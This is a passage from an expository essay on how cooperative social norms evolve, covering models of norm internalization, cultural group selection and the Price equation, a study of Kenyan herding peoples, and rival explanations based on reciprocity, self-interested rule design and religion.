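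Once everyone internalizes the useful norm, that state appears to be stable, but it is harder to reach. The first few internalizers will mostly have children with people who lack both the gene and the norm. Each child then has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene and, if so, a one-in-two chance of taking up the norm, so only a quarter end up with both. With two surviving children per couple, the advantage has to be greater than 2, rather than 1, for internalizers to replace themselves. Gintis suggests several ways to overcome this, including very useful norms, parents who pass on the norm more than half the time, and internalizers who tend to marry each other.

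An altruistic norm can then "hitchhike" on the useful one. Suppose it reduces its followers' fitness by a fraction *s*, and that pressure of strength γ from people outside the family, such as gossip, rituals and schooling, converts those who did not learn it from their parents. The norm persists if γ is greater than *s*. But people also copy those who are doing well, which works against altruism, so the norm survives only if the strength of copying is below (γ − *s*)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.3 and *s* = 0.05, the limit is about 0.36.

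This mechanism doesn't guarantee that the hitchhiking norm is good for anyone. A wasteful or cruel norm could spread in the same way, and Gintis relies on selection between groups to eliminate such norms. In his simulations of 256 groups, the share of people with the altruistic norm rose from 10% to more than 85%, and no group with a harmful norm survived.

Gintis argues that evolution didn't produce people who internalize useful norms and ignore altruistic ones because norms aren't labelled as one or the other, and a gene that helped people resist one altruistic norm would be no use against the next. He also argues that people need to internalize useful norms, rather than just follow them out of self-interest, because people pursue what they want, and evolved wants track fitness badly when culture changes faster than genes can. Someone who doesn't care about hygiene won't imitate a clean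 neighbour merely because cleanliness would help him have more surviving children. This is a good reason to expect some internalization, but the model assumes that the first norm is useful and doesn't show how often taught norms are useful.

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, started with individuals who care almost entirely about material gain. Members of a group choose whether to join in collective work (*x* = 1 or 0) and whether to punish free riders (*y* = 1 or 0). They try to maximize

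*u* = (1 − η)π + η(*v*ₓ*x* + *v*ᵧ*y*),

where π is the material payoff, *v*ₓ and *v*ᵧ are the values that the group's norm places on joining in and on punishing, and η is the person's inherited ability to internalize norms. At η = 0 only the payoff counts, and at η = 1 only the norm does. Selection acts on the material results, and η can rise or fall over the generations.

In the four-player game from the first section, contributing leaves a player 12 units worse off than free riding, so a player contributes without any threat of punishment if η*v*ₓ is greater than 12(1 − η). If *v*ₓ, the value of contributing under the norm, is 12, η must be above 0.5. If *v*ₓ is 36, η only has to be above 0.25.

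Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalization evolved much more easily when the norm promoted punishing free riders, and that praising cooperation as strongly as possible was ineffective. A person who internalizes a norm of contributing changes only their own contribution and bears the burden of it, but people who internalize a norm of punishing can make free riding unprofitable for everyone, including members with η = 0. Most simulations ended with intermediate levels of internalization. Some also produced a few "oversocialized" individuals who would make extreme sacrifices for their group, or "undersocialized" ones whom norms did not affect at all.

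Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the simulation with 121 combinations of *v*ₓ and *v*ᵧ, and found that placing a higher value on cooperation could reduce it. When the norm gave cooperation the highest value, 1.0, and punishment 0.5, only about 3% of people cooperated, probably because free riders exploited those who had internalized the norm. When both values were 0.5, cooperation evolved reliably. They then gave the early population a tendency to copy the majority, which they assumed had evolved for other purposes. Cooperation rose above 70% under the norm that had failed before. In many runs, conformity held the first cooperative groups together, and punishers later took over that role.

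These results depend on how the simulated people learn. When Kido and Takezawa let children inherit their parents' behaviour instead of starting at random, conformity became so strong that cooperation could not emerge once free riding was common. Their model also assumes the norm already exists, so it can explain why people would internalize a norm of punishing free riders but not where that norm came from.

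Other models suggest that cooperation can increase without everyone internalizing a norm, and that internalization doesn't make a society equal. In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize (2021)*, many offences go undetected and people know their chances of escaping punishment. People who internalize the norm remain a minority but raise cooperation among the rest. In *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, individuals work together and then fight over what they have produced, and groups that start out equal become cooperative but hierarchical.

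### Has culture domesticated humans?

Wentworth's critic, apparently Kulveit, claimed that culture has domesticated humans even more thoroughly than breeding has domesticated dogs. If that means genetic change, the models above show how it could have happened. Norms affect who finds partners, who gets help and whom the group drives out, so over many generations they could favour people who adopt norms easily. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* adds that even selfish people have reason to prefer partners who enjoy sharing for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several researchers think that culture produced "tribal social instincts", including a capacity for norms and emotions such as guilt, pride and loyalty.

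But a model shows only that something could have happened, not that it did. Culture has certainly changed some human genes. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. There is no comparably clear genetic evidence for guilt or respect for rules. The psychologist Celia Heyes believes that explicit thinking about rules is more like reading, a skill that culture builds in each child out of general learning abilities. The philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts that norm psychology evolved, but argues that its core first served to pass on complex skills such as toolmaking. If so, it was used for cooperation only later.

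In the models by Gintis and by Gavrilets and Richerson, genes provide a general susceptibility to norms, and other people supply the content. A baby adopted into another culture would therefore grow up with that culture's norms. This is another way the comparison with dogs is misleading, since breeders gave sheepdogs a specific urge to herd. Gintis also warns that socialization cannot make people accept every norm, and notes that no society has lasted long on the principle of giving according to one's ability and taking according to one's needs.

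The critic's main objection to Wentworth is that culture influences what people feel drawn to, and this holds whether Heyes or her opponents are right. The further claim that humans are more domesticated than dogs isn't based on any agreed measure of domestication.

### What twin studies and country comparisons can show

Twin studies seem to offer a more direct way to separate what people learn from what they are born with. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that differ between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in their values, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. In the simplest version, heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins' answers correlated at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.22, heritability would be 2 × (0.40 − 0.22) = 0.36, meaning that genetic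 differences account for 36% of the variation. Studies of values commonly find heritabilities between about a quarter and a half, and find that growing up in the same home explains little of the variation.

International surveys also seem to show less cultural influence on values than one might expect. The importance people place on values such as tradition, achievement and security varies much more within countries than between country averages. The country a person lives in typically accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation.

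Neither figure shows that values owe little to culture, because both describe differences between people. Suppose that without any teaching, people's concern for returning lost property would be 2 out of 10, and that every family and school in a country raises it by 5 points. Temperament then adds or subtracts up to 1 point, so everyone ends up between 6 and 8. If genes caused all the differences in temperament, the heritability of this value would be 100%, even though most of its strength came from teaching. A twin study within that country couldn't detect the effect of this teaching, because all the twins would have received it.

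Genes can also influence which values people learn from others and how seriously they take them. A sociable girl may seek out more friends and pick up more of their values, and an anxious boy may take warnings about sin more seriously than his brother does. When such differences in temperament are inherited, twin studies count their effects on values as genetic. The strength of a value and its content can have different sources. For example, adults' devoutness is moderately heritable, but whether they are Catholic or Muslim depends mainly on who brought them up.

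A small difference between countries is equally ambiguous. If every country teaches children not to steal, surveys will show little difference between countries, however much the teaching matters. Countries also contain many cultures, so differences between religions, regions or groups of friends count as variation within a country. Surveys that ask about broad values can also miss differences in the rules people actually follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a comparison of small societies in which some groups cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in building houses and communal rituals. Their surroundings are much the same, so the difference probably comes from what they have learned.

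Nations also differ in how strictly they enforce norms. The psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues call a culture "tight" if it has many exacting norms and punishes deviations severely, and "loose" if it is more lenient. They argue that groups with a history of invasion, disease, natural disasters or scarcity tend to be tighter, because they needed closer coordination to survive. Two people could therefore give the same survey answer about the importance of obedience after growing up under very different pressure to obey.

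## How competition between groups spreads cooperative norms

Groups with different norms compete for land, members and wealth, and some norms help a group win. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were loyal and always ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. The modern theory of cultural group selection applies this idea to norms, which can spread because the groups that have them last longer, grow faster or attract imitators. Gintis needed such a process to remove harmful norms from his simulated societies. But within any one group, people who make sacrifices to cooperate tend to fall behind those who don't, so cooperative norms spread this way only if competition between groups outweighs competition within them.

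### Losing in each group and gaining overall

In the four-player game from the first section, free riders end up with 20 units more than contributors in every mixed group. If people copy neighbours who are doing well, or if richer people raise more children, free riding becomes more common in each group until nobody contributes. But groups with more contributors are richer overall.

Two imaginary villages of 100 people show how these effects combine. Village A has 80 cooperators and village B has 20. Each person's behaviour leaves *w* copies in the next generation, through children or imitators, where

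*w* = 1 − 0.2*x* + *p*.

Here *x* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a free rider, and *p* is the share of cooperators in the village. A villager therefore loses 0.2 by cooperating and gains up to 1 from living among cooperators.

| | Village A | Village B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Copies left by each cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
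| Copies left by each free rider | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Cooperators one generation later | 128 of 164 (78%) | 20 of 116 (17%) | 148 of 280 (53%) |

Cooperators lose ground in both villages but gain overall, because the village where most of them live grows faster. The population geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the two effects:

*w̄*Δ*x* = cov(*w*ⱼ, *x*ⱼ) + E[cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *x*ᵢⱼ)].

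On the left, Δ*x* is the change in the share of cooperators and *w̄* is the average number of copies per person. Covariance (cov) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The first term on the right compares groups, and is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more copies. The second term compares individuals within each group, then averages the results across groups (E). It is negative if cooperators leave fewer copies than their neighbours. For the two villages, the terms are 0.072 and −0.032, which add up to 0.040. Dividing by *w̄*, which is 1.4, gives a Δ*x* of about 0.029, so the share of cooperators rises from 50% to about 52.9%.

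The Price equation accounts for change in any population, but it doesn't predict that a trend will continue. If the two villages stayed apart and kept to the same rule, the overall share of cooperators would climb to about 60% after five generations and then fall, because by then village A would contain most of the population and its cooperators would still be losing to its free riders. For cooperation to keep spreading, something has to maintain the differences between groups or stop cooperators from losing within them.

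### How different groups have to be

F_ST is the share of total variation in a trait that lies between groups. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced it to describe how populations differ in their genes, and researchers now also use it for beliefs, songs and folk tales. F_ST is 0 if every group has the same mix of people, and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. In the village example, the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so F_ST is 0.36.

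Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, explain why this number matters for cooperation. Suppose a cooperator pays a cost *c*, and a group made up entirely of cooperators gives each member a benefit *b*. The *Supplementary Materials* to their paper put these payoffs into the Price equation, which becomes

*w̄*Δ*x* = (*b* − *c*) × (variance between groups) − *c* × (average variance within groups).

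Cooperation spreads if the right-hand side is positive. Dividing by *c* and by the variance between groups turns that into

(*b* − *c*)/*c* > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST.

The left-hand side is the average gain per member when a whole group cooperates, as a multiple of the personal cost. The condition simplifies to *b* × F_ST > *c*. The villages meet it easily, since 0.8/0.2 is 4 and 0.64/0.36 is about 1.8. It is much harder to meet in the four-player game. Full cooperation leaves each player 12 units better off, but a contributor ends 20 units behind a free rider in the same group, so the ratio is 0.6 and F_ST has to exceed 0.625. That is about the difference between a group where 90% contribute and one where 10% do.

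In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared the genetic and cultural differences between neighbouring populations. Their cultural data came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. In *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, the science writer Razib Khan gives the thresholds that follow from the 2009 paper's median values. The other two columns express these thresholds as F_ST and as an example with two groups of equal size.

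| | Group gain must exceed personal cost by a factor of | F_ST | Equivalent to a trait found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 311.5 | 0.0032 | 53% of one group and 47% of the other |
| Culture | 14.15 | 0.066 | 63% of one group and 37% of the other |

If following a norm takes each person a day's work, the norm has to bring an average net gain of more than 14 days' work per member to spread at the cultural threshold, and more than 311 days' at the genetic one. So group selection is far more plausible for norms than for genes. But a 14-fold gain is still a demanding requirement, and many useful norms would fail to meet it if nothing offset the work for their followers.

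The estimates also depend on which groups are competing. Within a single country, only about 1% to 2% of the variation in survey answers on cultural norms lies between ethnic groups, which would raise the cultural threshold to between 49 and 99. The threshold for genes, on the other hand, may be lower than estimated. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that our ancestors in the last ice age lived in smaller populations, where chance would have made groups more genetically different. The economist Samuel Bowles had used a genetic F_ST of 0.076 for such groups, which lowers the threshold to about 12, roughly the same as for culture. Bell and colleagues doubt that data from living populations support an F_ST that high.

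The condition also assumes that the cost and benefit of cooperating are the same whatever other people do. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a stag gives each hunter 3 units, a hare gives 1, and hunting stag alone gives nothing. Stag hunters then do better on average than hare hunters once more than a third of the people around them hunt stag, and stag hunting can spread without differences between groups. When almost everyone hunts hare, stag hunting can spread only if F_ST is above one third.

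Beheim and Bell found that differences between groups can slow the spread of a useful norm. Suppose traders do well only with partners who use the same weights, and most traders in a region already use the better of two systems. The minority gain by switching if they mix with the majority, but they have little reason to switch if they live in separate villages where everyone uses the worse system. A high F_ST therefore favours costly sacrifice for the group, but not every norm that benefits a group.

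### What keeps neighbouring groups different

Genetic differences between neighbouring groups stay small largely because people move and have children elsewhere. Unlike genes, norms can change when people move, because migrants can adopt those of their new group. Suppose 90% of one village and 10% of another follow a norm, and the villages swap a tenth of their people every generation. If the migrants keep their old ways and pass them on, after ten generations the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 9. If nine out of ten migrants adopt the local norm instead, the gap is still about 65 points.

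Children seem well equipped to make this change. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, published in July 2025, put children into an unfamiliar social setting where people behaved either more or less kindly. By middle childhood, they quickly learned what was usual there, guessed how people would behave in situations they hadn't seen, and acted on those guesses when they faced a dilemma themselves, but only in that setting. This is direct evidence for one part of the theory, although a brief experiment may not resemble a move to a new country.

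Conformity can increase the differences between groups. Imagine that every learner in the two villages from the earlier example looks at three people and copies the majority. In village A, where 80% cooperate, about 90% of learners will see a majority of cooperators. In village B, about 10% will. One round of such learning raises F_ST from 0.36 to about 0.63. Copying a few prestigious individuals can also make groups more different, because each group's behavior then depends on the habits of a handful of people. Accents and styles of dress help maintain these differences. Preschool children, for instance, prefer to learn from people who share their accent.

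Sanctions make the condition easier to meet by reducing the disadvantage cooperators face within their group. In village A, a free rider leaves 0.2 more copies than a cooperator. If the villagers punish free riders so that each leaves 0.3 fewer, cooperators come out 0.1 ahead and selection inside the village favours them. Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, in *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, give the example of tipping in restaurants. Not tipping in a country where people tip may embarrass a diner's friends, and tipping where nobody does may draw the same scorn, so either habit is stable once it is common. Sanctions can also maintain useless or harmful norms, so they explain why norms last but not why so many of them are cooperative.

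On this view, competition between groups selects among norms that are already stable. It doesn't have to offset the losses of people who make sacrifices while their neighbours exploit them, so the factor of 14 no longer applies in the same way. Much of the disagreement among modellers is about this point. Chudek and colleagues report that models by Lehmann and colleagues challenge some of their conclusions. They reply that those models make different assumptions about how strong cultural learning is compared with mixing between groups, and about whether groups can settle on more than one stable norm.

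The theory still has to explain how the first group came to cooperate, which Kido and Takezawa's model also left open. Chudek and colleagues suggest that luck plays a large part. A prestigious person may happen to champion the norm, and others may copy it because of that person's prestige. Once most people in the group have adopted it, conformity spreads it to the rest. They doubt that people usually reach good norms by foresight, because groups are bad at predicting complicated outcomes, leaders often have interests of their own, and many societies still have institutions that hurt them.

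If groups keep most of their norms as they grow and split, their cultures should form family trees, as languages do. *Transmission coupling mechanisms* (Boyd and Richerson, 2010) points out that cultural group selection depends on the same kinds of mechanisms that produce such trees. Researchers have found this pattern in language families and in some features of social organization. Among Austronesian-speaking peoples, for instance, political complexity seems to have risen and fallen in small steps. A family tree shows that people inherit culture, but it would look much the same if groups had never competed.

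### Three ways for a norm to spread

Norms can spread when groups defeat their rivals or when rivals fall apart. The losers need not die, because survivors often join other groups and adopt those groups' norms. Chudek and colleagues cite the expansion of the Nuer at the expense of the Dinka, two cattle-herding peoples in what is now South Sudan. Customs about bride-price, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, gave the Nuer a motive to expand, and a kinship system that united distant relatives gave them a military advantage. Peaceful growth can also spread norms. During the 20th century, the relative sizes of American Protestant churches changed mainly because of differences in birth rates, and conversion mattered less.

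Migration can also spread norms, if people leave groups that work badly for groups that work better. In a laboratory experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, participants moved from groups without sanctions to groups with sanctions, where payoffs were higher, and adopted the norms of their new groups. Outside the laboratory, many migrants move to countries where people respect the law more. The receiving group's norms gain followers only if the newcomers adopt them, which is another reason the children's experiment matters. If many newcomers kept their old norms, they would shrink the difference that attracted them.

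Finally, people can copy a more successful group without joining it. Ladinos in Guatemala adopted beliefs about conserving the forest from their Itza Maya neighbours, who had high local prestige. German dye makers built the first industrial research laboratories in the 19th century and dominated the world market by 1900. British and American firms, universities and governments later copied the system.

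*When groups attract* (September 2026) suggests that copying groups could especially favour cooperation. It simulates behaviour on 24 real networks of between 31 and 510 people, including politicians who work together, historians who write together and people who exchange emails. In the five political networks, the benefits of cooperation had to reach a threshold nearly 12 times as high when simulated people imitated individuals as when they imitated groups. Cooperators also tended to adopt group imitation, so the two could reinforce each other. Because the behaviour is simulated, the result doesn't show that people in these networks imitate groups.

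Copying is probably the fastest of the three routes, but outsiders can see that a neighbouring town is rich much more easily than they can tell which of its rules made it so. A person also can't try out a new court system or a rule for sharing water alone, because such rules work only when enough people follow them. Less successful groups usually copy only some of their neighbours' practices. The theory then has to explain why they chose those practices, and the reason may have had nothing to do with the neighbours' success.

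### How long conquest takes

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tested whether the slowest form of group competition, in which conflict breaks up groups and the survivors scatter or join others, could spread norms fast enough to matter. They used ethnographies of New Guinea to estimate how often groups there broke up this way. At the rates they found, a norm that benefits groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region.

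A simple calculation can explain numbers of this size. Suppose that 10% of groups have a norm that protects them from break-up, and that 10% of the other groups disappear every generation. The remaining groups then grow and split to fill the empty land. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it rises by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation, so the norm reaches 90% of groups in about 42 generations, or roughly 1,040 years at 25 years per generation. If 20% of the groups without the norm disappear each generation, it takes about 490 years.

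A norm that protected groups less reliably would take longer to spread. The New Guinea estimate is of how fast selection could work, and the researchers didn't follow a particular norm as it spread. Conquest that takes 1,000 years to spread a norm could have contributed to the growth of societies over roughly the last 10,000 years, but it is far too slow to explain changes in attitudes within a lifetime. If competition between groups contributes to those changes, it must do so mostly through migration and copying.

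### Four herding peoples in Kenya

A population whose norm forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same norm should have an advantage over one whose norm forbids stealing only from relatives. Members of the second population go on robbing one another, so over time it should shrink, lose people to the first or adopt its norm. If this has happened often, norms of cooperation should cover strangers who share a culture and weaken as cultural differences grow. Handley and Mathew (2020) tested this prediction in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*.

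The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats in the dry north of Kenya. They compete for pasture and water, and sometimes raid one another's herds. Handley and Mathew sampled 793 people from nine clans, and 759 of them said whether they agreed with 49 statements about cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life, and customs that mark group membership. The researchers calculated F_ST for each statement and averaged the results. The averages ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people and between territorial sections of the Turkana, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples.

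To measure cooperation, the researchers told participants 16 short stories whose main character could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Participants judged whether the main character had acted rightly. Each participant heard about only one kind of stranger, who came from the same clan, another clan or another people, or, for some participants, from a particular section of the Turkana or from the Samburu.

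Cooperation fell steeply as cultural difference rose. When F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would endorse the cooperative act nearly halved. Geographical distance had no significant effect. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best. The researchers hadn't predicted this, but it fits their view that war has been the main form of competition between these groups.

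Of the acts described in the stories, participants were most willing to approve of sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man on his way to hospital, even when the stranger belonged to another people. They were least willing to approve of letting a stranger sell one's cow in town and bring back the money. Handley and Mathew think this much trust may require people to deal with each other repeatedly.

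The Rendille were an exception to the main pattern, endorsing cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they are culturally closer to other Rendille. They are a smaller and militarily weaker people and depend on good relations with the Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out the norm by deliberation. The Borana were the most generous towards other peoples, perhaps because Islam has encouraged a broader ethic of giving. Both cases suggest that norms can extend cooperation across cultural borders when people have a reason to cooperate.

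The study is the most direct test of its kind, but participants judged hypothetical behaviour, and people don't always do what they call right. Cultural difference and distance were so closely correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate, although the correlation was weaker for raiding norms. The study also assigned the same F_ST value, an average over all six pairs of peoples, to everyone who heard about an unspecified other people. Much of the result may therefore come from participants favouring their own people over outsiders in general, which many theories predict.

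Handley and Mathew reply with an argument that doesn't depend on the statistics. Peace between these peoples would benefit nearly everyone. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know the harm it does, and elders periodically try to negotiate treaties. If people adopted norms because they served their interests, the ban on raiding should extend to their neighbours. But it protects only fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million, and the norms encourage raids on outsiders. Men beat and fine warriors of their own age group who show cowardice on a raid. Competition between groups would explain both the wide cooperation and its limit, although theories based on individual interests explain them differently. Under either explanation, part of the group's benefit from these norms comes from harming outsiders.

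### The wider case and recent tests

The case for cultural group selection combines four claims. People inherit norms through learning, groups differ in the norms they pass on, these differences affect which groups succeed, and norms look designed to help groups function. The first two have the best support. In one Tanzanian village, for example, researchers had people from two ethnic groups play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The Sukuma made some of the most generous offers ever recorded, while the Pimbwe offered little. The Sukuma also have an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack.

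Evidence for the third claim is more mixed. In an analysis of more than 800 American communes, those that demanded costly rituals tended to last longer. The rituals may have kept out free riders and strengthened commitment, but highly committed people may also be more willing to accept hard rituals and to stay. Handley and Mathew cite a study of firms as the strongest earlier evidence, because it found that greater competition between firms caused more cooperation inside them. Modern companies, with their contracts and managers, may not be a good guide to how small societies competed in prehistory.

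It is even harder to test the claim that institutions look designed to help groups because groups competed. Religious rituals can bond a group, shared languages let people explain rules, and courts restrain cheats. But people can also build useful institutions on purpose, and powerful members can impose self-serving rules that happen to help the group. Defenders of the theory concede that nobody has accurately measured how strong any of the three routes has been in human history, but they argue that other theories have more trouble explaining cooperation among large numbers of unrelated people.

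Recent experiments have tested parts of this process. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten undergraduates play a version of the common-pot game for ten rounds. Players could exchange written messages and punish those who held back, and punishment worked better when more players joined in. Each group then passed written advice to the next group or sent some of its members to join it. Over successive generations, the groups became better at coordinating punishment. The experiment shows a cooperative practice building up through teaching, but it doesn't show competition between groups, because each line of groups passed its practices to its own successors.

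Field evidence suggests that culturally different neighbours don't always treat one another as rivals. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, published in January 2025, studied two communities in Colombia where indigenous Emberá and Afrocolombians live near each other. People favoured their own group in their relationships and when they gave away money in experimental games. But open hostility was rare, some individuals cooperated across ethnic lines almost every day, and only one of the two communities showed evidence that people preferred to exploit outsiders. The communities differed in how evenly the two ethnic groups shared land, political influence and bargaining power, which cultural distance alone doesn't capture.

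## Explanations of cooperative norms without competition between groups

Cooperative norms may also spread because the people who follow and enforce them benefit, even in a group that has no rivals. On this view, villagers ban theft because each wants to keep their own goods and together they can punish thieves. Supporters accept that norms sometimes pass from one group to another, but they doubt that competition between groups is the main reason so many norms help people cooperate.

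### Reciprocity and reputation

In the four-player game from the first section, free riding pays if people play only once. Suppose instead that the same four people keep playing, and that everyone stops contributing for good once anyone free rides. A cheat earns 44 units instead of 32 in that round, but only 20 instead of 32 in every later one. Cheating therefore gains 12 units once and loses 12 in each round that follows. If *q* is the chance that any round leads to another, the expected number of later rounds is *q*/(1 − *q*), and contributing pays when

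12 × *q*/(1 − *q*) > 12,

which means that *q* must be above 0.5. Nobody in this calculation cares about the group, and there is no second group.

Threatening to stop contributing is a crude way to deter cheating, because carrying out the threat hurts the innocent along with the cheat. Reputation lets people target the cheat. If they hear what he did, they can refuse to lend to him or hire him while they go on cooperating with each other.

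Repeated interaction can sustain wasteful norms just as well as useful ones, so opponents of cultural group selection need another explanation of why people so often settle on the useful ones.

### Rules that suit their enforcers

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* that people choose rules they expect to benefit from. They assume that people can tell how others' behaviour affects them, prefer behaviour that benefits them and try to enforce it, but differ in their power to do so. Many models of group selection assume instead that everyone loses the same amount by punishing, and that people punish for reasons unrelated to how the rule affects them. In these models, any rule can be stable. If people enforce the rules that benefit them, rules should serve everyone where power is roughly equal and serve the powerful where power is unequal.

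Several groups of rough equals have deliberately designed useful rules. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, spent ten years working out a system that limited overfishing and quarrels by assigning fishing spots at random and rotating them regularly. Miners in the California Gold Rush, who had no working criminal courts, voted for rules on property and safety and jointly punished offenders. After colonial control receded, men on the island of Ambae in Vanuatu wrote laws by asking what caused the most conflict in their village and what penalty each offence deserved.

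Chudek and colleagues doubt that people usually reach good norms by foresight. These cases count against that view, but the problems were local and familiar, and people could soon see whether a rule worked. It is harder to believe that anyone foresaw how a marriage system or a religion would affect a society over several generations.

When some people have more power than others, the rules often favour the powerful. A study of Malagasy households found 39 rules about authority, most of them governing how a man's wife and children should treat him. They could not eat before he did, walk in front of him or bring a case against him, even if he was in the wrong. Older men in many societies reserve certain foods for themselves. On merchant ships, where the law let captains use force, the rules were autocratic and favoured the captain. Pirates, who owned their ships jointly and whose captains had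 no legal backing, had more democratic rules and shared what they took.

Most of this evidence consists of examples that Singh and colleagues picked to illustrate their predictions, so it can't show how often the predictions fail. They also cite a more systematic comparison of 19 Polynesian societies. Where rulers commonly used force against their own people, the rules gave more food to chiefs and gentry, and commoners lost their property rights. Cause and effect may run both ways, since a chief who receives more food can also use more force.

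The theory is less able to explain why people obey when nobody is watching. Singh and colleagues assume that rules which go against people's interests need outside enforcement, and suggest that inner motivation often develops later. Yet most people in the red-light experiments waited when there was no penalty, so self-interest may explain what a rule requires better than why people follow it.

### Gods as police

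Many people believe in gods who punish those who wrong others. One explanation is that such beliefs make people cooperate, which helps their societies grow. Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues, in *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing* (2025), propose that people promote these beliefs to control one another. A trader who worries that her partners will cheat expects them to cheat less if they fear divine punishment, so she has a reason to promote belief in a god who punishes cheats. Her partners have the same worry about her. She may also gain a reputation for protecting the public good.

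The result is a religion that serves mutual benefit if everyone polices everyone else in this way, or what Fitouchi and colleagues call an extractive religion if some people can use the belief to exploit others. In both cases, the belief persists as long as people think that others need it, whether or not it works. This would also help explain why such religions decline in modern societies. Some believers may think this way themselves. A member of the Ona, a people of Tierra del Fuego, once told an ethnographer that real supernatural forces existed but that some false beliefs were also useful because they helped to keep order.

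The account also has to explain why the belief's intended audience accepts it. Perhaps believing in a watchful god helps them make sense of their misfortunes, or professing the belief makes them look trustworthy.

There is some evidence that belief in watchful, punishing gods changes behaviour. Lang and colleagues (2019) had people divide money in experimental games, and those who saw their gods as more watchful and punishing gave more to distant strangers of the same religion. This fits the theory that such gods help large societies to cooperate, although generous people may simply be more likely to picture their gods this way. The finding is also compatible with the policing account, which allows the belief to change behaviour but doesn't require it to. Larger societies are also more likely to have moralizing gods, but *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that the databases behind such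 findings have many gaps and don't represent the world's cultures well.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality as a whole is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, a theory he calls "morality-as-cooperation". He uses game theory to identify situations in which both sides can gain, and predicts that people everywhere will regard the behaviour that solves each problem as morally good. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested seven such predictions.

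| Value | Problem | Behaviour that solves it | Societies with evidence, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Relatives share genes | Caring for kin | 47 |
| Group loyalty | People gain by coordinating | Joining in, following local customs | 44 |
| Reciprocity | Free riders exploit exchanges | Returning favours, avenging injuries | 43 |
| Bravery | Fights are costly to both sides | Displaying strength and courage | 32 |
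| Respect | Fights are costly to both sides | Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Fairness | Two sides claim something they can divide | Compromising, splitting it | 9 |
| Property | Someone wants what another already holds | Leaving it with the holder | 54 |

Bravery and respect together let rivals avoid a damaging fight, because one shows his strength and the weaker one gives way. "Cooperation" here includes deferring to someone because he would win. Fairness also depends on strength, since one solution to the bargaining problem divides the goods in proportion to each side's bargaining power, so the shares are equal only when both sides have equal power.

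The researchers took 3,460 paragraphs from an archive of ethnographies, covering ethics and norms in 60 societies around the world. Two of them read each paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had judged relevant, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered morally good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other paragraphs showed that they also valued respect for property.

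This is strong evidence against the claim that no moral value is common to very different cultures, but the criteria behind the near-perfect score were loose. A mention of "family loyalty" was enough to count as approval, and respect for property required only that people didn't steal from their own group. The readers' first judgments of fairness agreed poorly, because the third reader had counted sharing in general as fairness. The study also didn't measure how strongly people held each value or which one took priority when two conflicted. Societies that valued property differed over who could own what, and some of them allowed slavery.

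The result also cannot show how these norms spread. Competition between groups should produce praise for loyalty, bravery and obedience too. Gintis, whose models rely on such competition, welcomed the study as support for his work.

In comments published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralize about sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the Indian ban on killing cows as another example. Curry and colleagues replied that infidelity breaks an agreement between partners, that rules about corpses can protect public health, and that Hindus may see cows as family or as a mark of group identity. Some of these explanations are plausible, but the seven categories can be interpreted so broadly that a critic would struggle to find a rule outside them.

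Smith and Kurzban also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared payment. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Curry and colleagues answered that their theory predicts this, because people who can cooperate in several ways will prefer the one that benefits them most. This is close to Singh's view that people agree fairness is good and then push for the version that benefits them.

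### What cultural selection maximizes

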